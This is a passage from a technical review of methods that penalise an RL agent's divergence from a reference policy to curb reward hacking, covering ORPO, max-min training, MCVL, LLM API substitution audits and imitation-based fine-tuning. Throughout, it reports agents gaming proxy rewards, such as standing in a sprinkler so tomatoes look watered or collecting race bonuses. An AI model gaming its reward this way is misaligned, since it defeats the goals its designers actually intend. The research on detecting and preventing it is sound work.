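2. Train the discriminator to tell the two sets of records apart, and read off the density ratio μ/μ_ref for each pair.
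3. Estimate χ² as the average of this ratio, minus 1, over the agent's records.
4. From the proxy reward at each step, subtract λ × (ratio − 1)/√χ².
5. Update the policy with PPO, using the adjusted rewards.

The amount subtracted in the fourth step comes from the derivative of √χ². When the agent spends slightly more time at a pair, χ² grows at a rate of twice the density ratio at that pair, so √χ² grows at a rate of the density ratio divided by √χ². Subtracting a constant from the ratio doesn't change which policy is best.

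The ratio is an exponential of the discriminator's output, so it can become extremely large. ORPO therefore caps the adjustment to the reward and discards the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating χ². Training crashed without the cap. But the cap makes the penalty for entering a state the reference policy never visits finite, whereas the theorem requires an infinite one.

### Results in four environments

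The tests use the traffic simulator and three other environments. (A fifth test involves a chatbot, for which penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent because each response counts as a single step.)

| Environment | True reward | Proxy reward | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | short commutes | average speed | clone of a standard model of human driving |
| Pandemic | includes the political cost of decisions | leaves out some political cost | clone of hand-written and real government strategies |
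| Glucose | patient's health | gives priority to the cost of insulin | clone of a hand-tuned insulin controller |
| Tomato watering | watered tomatoes | also rewards standing in a sprinkler, where all tomatoes look watered | policy trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions |

The next table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best weight for each penalty. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

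| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Action penalty, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Action penalty, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| State penalty, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| State penalty, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 |
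| State-action penalty, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| State-action penalty, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent did much worse than the reference policy in all four environments. In the glucose simulator, neither action penalty improved on the reference policy, while the chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancy closed about 86% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In traffic, action penalties did nearly as well as occupancy penalties, so the advantage of measuring occupancy varies a lot between tasks.

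In tomato watering, training with the best occupancy penalty beat training on the true reward. The last row is therefore not a strict upper limit, since training can fail to find the best policy.

The pandemic results are much weaker. The penalty prevented most of the damage from the proxy, but the best penalized policy reached a true reward of only −10.24, about a fifth of the way from the reference policy to the −2.65 reached by training on the true reward. One likely reason is that a policy that scores −2.65 behaves very differently from the reference policy, a clone of past strategies, so a strong penalty rules it out. The proxy also leaves out part of the political cost, and staying near a reference policy can't supply a goal that the proxy omits.

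The results depend heavily on the penalty's weight. In tomato watering, the state-action chi-squared penalty gave a true reward of 0.60 at a weight of 0.001, which is worse than using no penalty, but 9.04 at a weight of 0.0025. In the glucose simulator, increasing the weight from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered the true reward from −47.5 thousand to −113.3 thousand, well below the reference policy's. In theory, a very strong penalty should reproduce the reference policy, so errors in the discriminator may explain the drop.

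Liu and colleagues point out that choosing the best weight in each case also required the true reward. Choosing an imitator's hyperparameters presents the same difficulty. The theorem's formula for λ doesn't obviously solve the problem. In all four environments, the best chi-squared occupancy penalty had a weight of 0.2σ, which the formula gives for a correlation of 0.98. If the real correlation was lower, an agent could have raised its penalised reward at that weight and still lost true reward.

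### The worst reward with the same correlation

In 2026, Liu and colleagues used the same definition to find the true reward under which a given policy scores worst, out of all those that have correlation r with the proxy. They then trained policies to do as well as possible under this worst-case reward, an approach they call max-min.

We can draw each rescaled reward as an arrow of length 1, where the cosine of the angle between two arrows is the correlation between the rewards. The agent's departure from the reference policy, μ/μ_ref − 1, is an arrow of length √χ². The agent's gain under a reward is this length times the cosine of the angle between the departure arrow and the reward arrow.

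In the earlier example, the departure has length 0.5 and the proxy gain is 0.4, so the angle between them has a cosine of 0.8 and is about 37°. A correlation of 0.8 puts the true reward another 37° from the proxy. In the worst case the angles add up to 74°, and the true gain is 0.5 × cos 74°, or 0.14. The general formula is

worst true gain = r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²).

This is tighter than the lower limit of 0.125 from ORPO's theorem. It is also the best possible, because some reward function with the required correlation produces exactly this gain.

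| Correlation | Limit from ORPO's theorem | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.202 | 0.229 |
| 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.140 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.066 | −0.060 |
| 0.3 | −0.257 | −0.166 |

Both limits always cross zero at the same correlation, because each is positive exactly when the two angles add up to less than 90°. The tighter formula therefore never guarantees an improvement when the older one doesn't, though it can change which policy looks best and so which policy training produces.

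### What a better-trained discriminator changes

Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's discriminator was barely trained in a program for a traffic simulator. An under-trained discriminator gives ratios that are too small for states the reference policy avoids, so the penalty there is too weak. In traffic, ORPO's policies spent 0.038% of their time, about one step in 2,600, in state-action pairs that the reference policy apparently never visits. Training the discriminator for longer cut this to 0.018%, and the max-min policies spent no time in such pairs. In tomato watering, the share fell from 0.025% to 0.003% with the better discriminator and to 0.001% with max-min.

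These shares are small, but the correlation doesn't measure the true reward for unvisited pairs. If each step in such a pair lowered the true reward by 10,000, ORPO's traffic policy would lose an average of 3.8 per step. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, the discriminator found no unvisited pairs, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed them.

The next table gives the true rewards from their experiments. Glucose rewards are in thousands, and traffic rewards are in different units from those in the earlier table. Linear max-min assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum, with no negative weights, of known features such as speed and the distance between cars.

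| Environment | Reference | ORPO | ORPO, better discriminator | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −675 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 | −9.90 |
| Glucose | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | not tested |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | not tested |

In these runs, the original ORPO did worse than the reference policy in the pandemic simulator, which counts as reward hacking under ORPO's own definition. A better discriminator fixed this and helped slightly with glucose, but it lowered the true reward in traffic and tomato watering. A weak discriminator may give an agent more room to improve as well as to hack, and that happened to help in those two environments.

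Max-min did much better in the worst case. With a correlation of 0.3 in traffic, the worst true gain was −19,600 standard deviations for ORPO and −268 for max-min. In the glucose simulator, with a correlation of 0.9, it was −27.5 for ORPO and −1.7 for max-min. (These figures leave out runs that entered unvisited pairs, where the worst case has no limit.)

But the reference policy scores 0 on this measure, because its distance from itself is 0. All the trained policies in the table scored below 0, so at these correlations neither theorem guaranteed that any of them would improve on the reference policy, although nearly all of them did. The theorems give a reason to penalise distance from the reference policy, but the evidence that the penalty works comes from the true rewards in the experiments.

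Narrowing the range of possible rewards makes the guarantee more useful. If the worst reward depends only on the proxy's features, the linear max-min policy has a guaranteed gain of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulator. However, the true rewards include commute time and political cost, which the proxies leave out. When Liu and colleagues allowed the worst reward to depend on the true reward's features, the guarantees fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

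The designer also has to choose a correlation for max-min. Liu and colleagues chose it using the worst-case result rather than the true reward, which avoids ORPO's problem. But the worst case depends on the assumed correlation, and they acknowledge that there is currently no principled way to find the best value. They suggest starting with a moderate one because training with 0.3 or 0.4 gave the most robust policies in traffic and tomato watering.

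### Whether any weight ranks the right policy first

A more basic objection is that improving an agent also moves it away from the reference policy. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, June 2026) tested how much this matters by comparing three policies in each of four grid worlds. The reference policy learned in a safe version of the world, where hacking was impossible. A hacking policy learned from the observed reward in the full world, and a third policy learned from the true reward.

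They then checked whether there is any weight λ > 0 for which the objective

observed return − λ × distance from the reference policy

ranks the true-reward policy above both of the others. Write J for the observed return and D for the distance, with subscripts T, H and R for the true-reward, hacking and reference policies. For the true-reward policy to beat the reference policy, λ must be less than (J_T − J_R)/D_T. If the hacking policy is further away than the true-reward policy, beating it requires λ to be greater than (J_H − J_T)/(D_H − D_T). (The paper's appendix prints this last condition with the sign reversed, as an upper limit.) The two requirements can contradict each other.

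The four worlds offer different temptations:

- In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom pays an unintended bonus of 5.
- In Absent Supervisor, the shortest route crosses a forbidden cell, and the agent gets a penalty for using it only when a supervisor is present.
- In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato.
- In Rocks and Diamonds, diamonds are worth 1 and rocks −1, but a switch makes each rock appear to be worth 10.

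Opryshko and colleagues trained the three policies ten times in each world. The table shows the percentage of these ten sets of three policies for which a suitable weight exists. An epsilon-greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimated value 95% of the time and acts at random the other 5%. A softmax policy gives every action some probability of being chosen, with higher probabilities for actions with higher estimated value.

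| Policies | Distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds no weight worked, probably because the hack earns so much reward that a penalty large enough to prevent it also rules out collecting more diamonds. Even the higher percentages overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because the weight could be chosen separately for each set of policies, with all three policies already known, whereas a designer would have to pick one in advance.

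In another respect, the test is harder than ORPO's task. It ranks three fixed policies without training any on the penalised reward. Training might find a fourth policy that improves on the reference policy without hacking, even if it falls short of the true-reward policy. The results therefore show that the penalty often can't select the best behaviour, but they don't show that it would lead to harm.

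### Why the reference policy matters

A one-step example shows why the same penalty can work with one reference policy and fail with another. An agent chooses among three actions. The usual action gives a reward of 0, the right one gives 1, and the hack appears to give 10. The reference policy tries the hack once in 10,000 choices. If the reference policy takes an action with probability q, a policy that always takes that action is at a distance of √χ² = √(1/q − 1) from the reference policy.

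| How often the reference policy takes the right action | Distance of the right policy | Distance of the hack | Weight must be below | Weight must be above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

With the first reference policy, any weight between 0.09 and 0.30 favours the right action. With the second, no weight does, because the right action is also highly unusual under that policy. Distance measures how unfamiliar a behaviour is, so a new way of doing a task well can be almost as distant as a new way of cheating at it.

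This helps explain why the two papers reach different results on tomato watering. The reference policy of Laidlaw and colleagues already waters tomatoes well, apart from its 10% of random actions. An agent can improve mainly by not making random moves, which keeps it close to the reference policy. But the sprinkler is at the end of a narrow hallway where random moves rarely lead. The reference policy of Opryshko and colleagues learned in a world without the bucket, and such policies carry over only imperfectly to the full world, so the true-reward policy may have had to move further from the reference policy.

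The methods also differ. ORPO trained a new policy and used its true reward to choose the weight, while the feasibility test compared existing policies. The test also estimated its distances from 1,000 runs of each policy. Tomatoes dry out at random, so many combinations of wet and dry tomatoes may appear in one policy's runs but not in another's by chance. That would exaggerate the distances, whereas ORPO's discriminator can treat similar combinations alike.

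A good reference policy also makes the theorem more useful. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the reference policy is within 0.2 standard deviations of the best possible true reward and the guaranteed gain is 0.125, the new policy is within 0.075 standard deviations of that best reward. A poor reference policy weakens the definition of reward hacking. If the reference policy is a dangerous driver, an agent that games the proxy but still does slightly better than that driver doesn't count as reward hacking. The penalty also doesn't correct the reference policy's faults, since abandoning a bad habit counts as distance.

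Opryshko and colleagues propose Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), an alternative that needs no reference policy. When an observed reward differs from what the agent's learned reward model predicts, MCVL trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it. It scores both by the agent's current estimate of return and discards the experience if learning from it lowers the score. This compares two possible future policies by reward, without measuring how far either has moved. In the four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, MCVL did about as well as training on the true reward.

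MCVL still needs trusted initial data, free of hacking, to learn from. Without any in Box Moving, it hacked like an ordinary agent. In tomato watering, it also needed a model of the environment that the bucket couldn't distort. The initial data may provide most of the protection, since freezing the reward model after it had learned from them, and accepting all later experience, worked as well as training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The check doesn't help if the reward model has already learned the flaw. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent collects bonuses instead of finishing the race. If its reward model gives high reward for bonuses, MCVL will accept every experience that teaches the agent to collect more of them.

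## Language models compared by the distribution of their outputs

One of the agents that Laidlaw and colleagues trained was a chatbot. For a chatbot, a penalty on actions and a penalty on occupancy are the same because of what counts as a state and an action when an agent only writes text.

### Text as states and actions

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treats the text so far, including the user's prompt, as the state and the next token as the action. The next state is the old text with the new token added, so chance plays no part in the transitions. Leaving out discounting, the occupancy of the step that adds token yₖ to an answer to prompt x is

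p(x) π(y₀ | x) π(y₁ | x, y₀) … π(yₖ | x, y₀ … yₖ₋₁).

At the last token, the factors after p(x) multiply to the probability of the whole answer, so comparing two models by occupancy means comparing their distributions over answers to each prompt. Unlike in a grid world, the occupancy measure here keeps the order of the visits, because each state contains everything the model has written so far.

One can also treat a whole answer as a single action. The occupancy measure is then p(x) π(y | x). The prompt distribution p(x) is the same for both models, so it cancels in the density ratio, and any f-divergence between the occupancy measures equals the f-divergence between the models' answer distributions, averaged over prompts.

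Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two penalties also agree token by token, but only for the KL divergence. The density ratio for a piece of text is the product of the ratios for its tokens. The logarithm in the KL divergence turns this product into a sum, so the token divergences add up over the answer. If two models have a KL divergence of 0.01 at each of 500 tokens, their distributions over answers have a KL divergence of 5. The chi-squared divergence has no logarithm, so it doesn't split into a sum over tokens.

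For the chatbot, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.4. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.2, while training with the KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and with the chi-squared penalty to 16.9.

### Agents that use tools

Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ when developers train language models over many turns or with tools. Their proof that the penalties are equal for tokens assumes that nothing in the environment is random and that only one sequence of actions leads to each state. A search engine or a file system can break both assumptions.

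If the state is the whole transcript, including the tools' responses, the penalties are the same even when those responses are random, because the probabilities of the responses cancel in the density ratio just as p(x) does. The penalties differ when the state describes the world that the agent acts on, such as its files or bookings, because many transcripts can lead to the same state of the world.

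Suppose two agents always book the same flight, but one first writes "Searching for flights" and the other "Looking up flights". The KL divergence between their actions is infinite, although they leave the world in the same state. Agents can also leave the world in very different states when the KL divergence between their actions is small, as in the doorway world. Suppose each command that an agent runs on a server has a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanently deleting a database, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the reference agent. Over 1,000 commands, the KL divergence between their actions averages less than 0.001 per command, but the database is deleted in 63% of the agent's runs and 10% of the reference agent's.

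### Testing which model an interface serves

Many people use language models through an API, an interface that sends their prompts to a model on a company's computers. They can't see which model answers. The company may have quantised it (stored its numbers less precisely to save money), trained it further, or replaced it with a cheaper one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether the API's answers could come from the same distribution as those of a reference version of the model.

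Their test uses MMD with a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. It is called the Hamming kernel, after the Hamming distance, which counts the positions that differ. With this kernel, the squared MMD is, up to a scale factor, the average over prompts of

Σᵢ Σᵥ (pᵢ(v) − qᵢ(v))²,

where pᵢ(v) and qᵢ(v) are the shares of the two models' answers that have token v at position i. To find out how large a value chance alone would produce, the researchers drew both samples from the reference model 1,000 times.

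In the main simulations, five models continued 25 passages from Wikipedia for up to 50 tokens. The altered versions were quantised or watermarked (a watermark slightly changes the choice of words so that software can recognise the text later). With an average of ten samples per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test's median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. It was much less likely to detect a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It detected further training more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data were computer code and the test used Wikipedia.

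A kernel that counts only identical answers as similar would detect any difference with enough data, but long answers almost never repeat exactly, just as two recordings of a robot may never contain the same joint angles. The Hamming kernel avoids this problem by also counting partial matches, but it can miss some differences altogether. Suppose a reference model gives "Paris, France" and "Rome, Italy" as examples of capitals equally often, and an altered model does the same with "Paris, Italy" and "Rome, France". The two models produce each word at each position with the same frequency, so the MMD between them is zero, although the altered model is always wrong.

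Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) that served four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's model. They flagged 11 of the 31. Each audit cost less than a dollar. On the Wikipedia task, one provider's version of Llama-3 8B had a squared MMD of 0.03 from Meta's original, about the same distance as a different model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

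Two versions can have a large distance between them and still be about equally accurate. On a set of programming problems, the squared MMD explained only 39% of the variation in the difference between two versions' accuracies. Some pairs were far apart even though both versions almost always failed, because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

### Partial substitution

A provider could also answer most requests with the advertised model and only some with a cheaper one. If the cheaper model answers a share ρ of requests, the difference between the average features shrinks by a factor of ρ, so

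squared MMD for the mixture = ρ² × squared MMD for full substitution.

At 10% substitution, the test has to detect a hundredth of the original value.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test designed with this kind of provider in mind. According to *DiFR* (2025), the test takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a local copy of the reference model. It scores each answer by how highly the reference model ranks its tokens, then records where the API's answer falls among the local ones. If the models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to fall in any position. *DiFR* distinguishes such tests, which compare distributions, from checks in which the provider and the checker choose tokens with the same random seed, which lets the checker compare individual answers.

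*API-TAIL* (2026) also points out that honest providers don't all run a model in the same way. They may change its temperature (how randomly it chooses tokens), discourage repetition, or add their own instructions. To avoid accusing them, an auditor must set the threshold high enough to allow for these differences. With such a threshold and 200 requests, adapted versions of the MMD and rank tests had no power to detect 10% substitution.

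The method that *API-TAIL* proposes looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. A token's surprisal is minus the logarithm of its probability. Each answer gets the score

z = Σ (surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(Σ variance of surprisal),

where the sums run over its tokens. The method first picks the temperature that brings the scores closest to averaging zero, which removes shifts that affect all the answers. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with what honest configurations produce.

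| Advertised model and type of request | Power against 10% substitution | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short answers | 33% | 3.5% |
| Qwen, ordinary use | 69% | 0.2% |
| Gemma, short answers | 89% | 0.3% |
| Gemma, ordinary use | 100% | 6.9% |

These figures are for one main substitute per advertised model. The false-alarm rates come from 26 real endpoints that appeared honest. The power in ordinary use was zero when the substitute was an older Qwen model served by its own developer, but 69% when another company served the same substitute.

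### Comparing agents' choices of tools

Agents can also be compared by which tools they use. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, give a model 20 requests, such as scheduling a meeting, together with several tools that could each do the job. They repeat each request 50 times and record which tool the model chooses. Their kernel is 1 if two choices for the same request are identical and 0 otherwise. This kernel works here because there are only a few tools and each choice recurs many times, but it would be useless for long answers.

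The test distinguished the two models in all 630 pairs drawn from 36 models, as did the two text-based tests. Their results differed when the researchers changed only a model's system prompt, the provider's standing instruction to the model. The table shows how many of five unchanged models each test wrongly reported as different.

| System prompt | Hamming MMD | Rank test | Tool choices |
|---|---|---|---|
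| A single space | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| About 50 tokens of customer-service instructions | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These are errors if the test is meant to check whether the provider runs the advertised model, but they may be correct if it is meant to check how the model behaves, because a system prompt can change what a user receives. Of nine real endpoints, the tool test accepted seven, the rank test two and the MMD test one, but nobody outside the companies knows which endpoints were genuine.

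The tool test also missed a partial substitution, accepting a mixture as GPT-4o when the smaller GPT-4o-mini answered half the requests. The squared distances that Wang and colleagues report for different mixtures fall roughly in proportion to ρ², once the small contribution from sampling noise is subtracted.

The test also records single choices rather than whole runs, and its tools are deliberately equivalent. A preference for one calendar over another can identify a model, but it doesn't show whether the model would misuse either. To assess alignment, a comparison would have to offer choices with different consequences.

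### Fine-tuning as matching an expert

Developers often teach a language model by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to predict each token of answers written by people or a stronger model. In reinforcement-learning terms, this is behavioural cloning. Sun shows that this training minimises the forward KL divergence from the expert's distribution over whole answers to the model's. Ke and colleagues likewise describe cloning as matching whole runs.

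Matching the occupancy of each partial answer gives a slightly different objective. The first token is part of every later state, so it affects all the later terms, while the last token affects only one. The weight on each token therefore falls steadily from the start of the answer to the end. Sun suggests that this may reduce compounding errors, since an early mistake can send the whole answer in the wrong direction.

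The forward KL divergence is mode-covering and barely penalises rare outputs that the expert would never produce. Suppose an expert never gives dangerous instructions, and a model gives them 1% of the time but otherwise answers exactly as the expert does. The forward KL divergence is only about 0.01, while the reverse is infinite. A developer could instead minimise the reverse divergence by training a discriminator, as in adversarial imitation.

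Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, point out a danger in using a discriminator between an expert's answers and a learner's as the reward. If the expert is GPT-4 and the learner is a much smaller model, the discriminator can tell their answers apart by choice of verbs or by formatting. The learner would then learn to sound like GPT-4 without necessarily giving better answers. Sun and van der Schaar instead train the discriminator to distinguish the small model's answers before fine-tuning from its answers afterward. These are more similar in style, so quality should account for more of the difference.

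The experiments used GPT-2 on a dataset about avoiding harm and a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on one about being helpful. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations. After fine-tuning, each model generated several answers per prompt and the discriminator picked the best. GPT-4 then compared the picked answers with those of the fine-tuned model alone, and with answers picked by a reward model trained on human preferences.

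| Dataset | Compared with | Preferred | Tied | Not preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | fine-tuning alone | 68% | 15% | 18% |
| Avoiding harm | preference-trained reward | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| Being helpful | fine-tuning alone | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| Being helpful | preference-trained reward | 32% | 30% | 38% |

So demonstrations alone did about as well as preference data. But GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, so it may have been biased towards answers that resembled its own. Sun and van der Schaar also scored answers with separate reward models, and their choice of training data for the discriminator again did better.

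### Wasserstein distance in training agents

Density ratios are hard to estimate for text because two sentences with the same meaning count as unrelated actions. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a Wasserstein distance to train agents that search for information over many turns. A separate encoder network turns each state and action into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that two ways of asking for the same fact end up close together. The Wasserstein distance uses the distance between embeddings as its ground cost.

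The training compares all the agent's steps with the steps from successful runs. Solving the transport problem also yields the ideal Wasserstein critic, which changes by at most 1 per unit of ground cost. The critic scores each step, so a useful search can receive credit even if the run later fails. GRPO, a common training method, gives every step in a run the same credit.

The scores are also less noisy than density ratios. If no two steps are further apart than D, the scores differ by at most D, so their variance is at most D²/4. The variance of the density ratios equals the chi-squared divergence from the agent's steps to the successful ones, which has no upper limit.

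The next table shows average scores on seven sets of search questions and success rates in TextCraft, a text-based game. The new method combines the score for each step with GRPO's credit for the whole run. The successful runs come either from the agent's current practice or from a stored collection.

| Task and model size | GRPO | PPO | Wasserstein, current successes | Wasserstein, stored successes |
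|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 3 billion parameters | 34.7 | 34.6 | 37.5 | 39.2 |
| Search, 7 billion | 39.5 | 40.5 | 44.1 | 43.9 |
| TextCraft, 3 billion | 81 | 76 | 84 | 86 |
| TextCraft, 7 billion | 87 | 89 | 93 | 93 |

The method improved every result and added less than 1% to the training time. But it introduced embeddings, credit for single steps and the Wasserstein distance together, so the table doesn't show how much the choice of distance mattered. When Jiang and colleagues trained the smaller model on the step scores alone, it did only slightly worse. The method still required someone to decide which of the stored runs had succeeded.

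### When a harmful answer looks like a harmless one

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the lower variance comes with bias. Steps with similar embeddings must get similar scores, even if one is useful and the other disastrous. For example, "Send the refund to the customer" and "Send the refund to my account" share most of their words, so their embeddings may be similar.

Every distance between texts has some version of this problem. Suppose an expert answers a question about cleaning products with "You should never mix bleach with ammonia", and two models give these answers:

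| Comparison with the expert's answer | "You should always mix bleach with ammonia" | "Keep bleach away from ammonia at home" |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with a different word, out of 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Words missing from the expert's answer | 1 | 5 |
| Identical to the expert's answer | no | no |
| Harmful | yes | no |

The Hamming kernel rates the dangerous answer as much closer to the expert's answer than the safe one is. An exact-match kernel treats both as equally different from the expert's. An embedding should bring the two safe answers closer together, but if it mostly reflects a sentence's topic, the dangerous answer will also stay close. Training a discriminator doesn't guarantee a better result, since the discriminator may rely on style.

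A designer can make the distance between models reflect harm, for example by adding a fixed amount C to the distance between two answers whenever exactly one of them is harmful. The Wasserstein distance between two models is then at least C times the difference between their rates of harmful answers, however similar the wording. Gao and colleagues describe a similar option for MMD, in which the only feature is whether an answer passes an automatic check. But someone has to write the check or label the answers, which amounts to supplying part of a reward function.

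The labels also have to be very accurate if harm is rare. Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's answers is harmful, and a classifier wrongly labels 1% of the harmless answers as harmful. About 99% of the answers it flags will then be harmless. A sample of 250 answers, the size used in the Wikipedia simulations, has a 97.5% chance of containing no harmful answers.

The wording of an answer may not determine whether it is harmful. "Yes, that dose is safe" can be right for one patient and dangerous for another, so the label must also depend on the prompt. For an agent with tools, the label may depend on facts that appear nowhere in the text. The command to delete a folder is the same whether the folder contains temporary files or the only copy of a hospital's records. A distance can distinguish the two cases only if the state includes the folder's contents.
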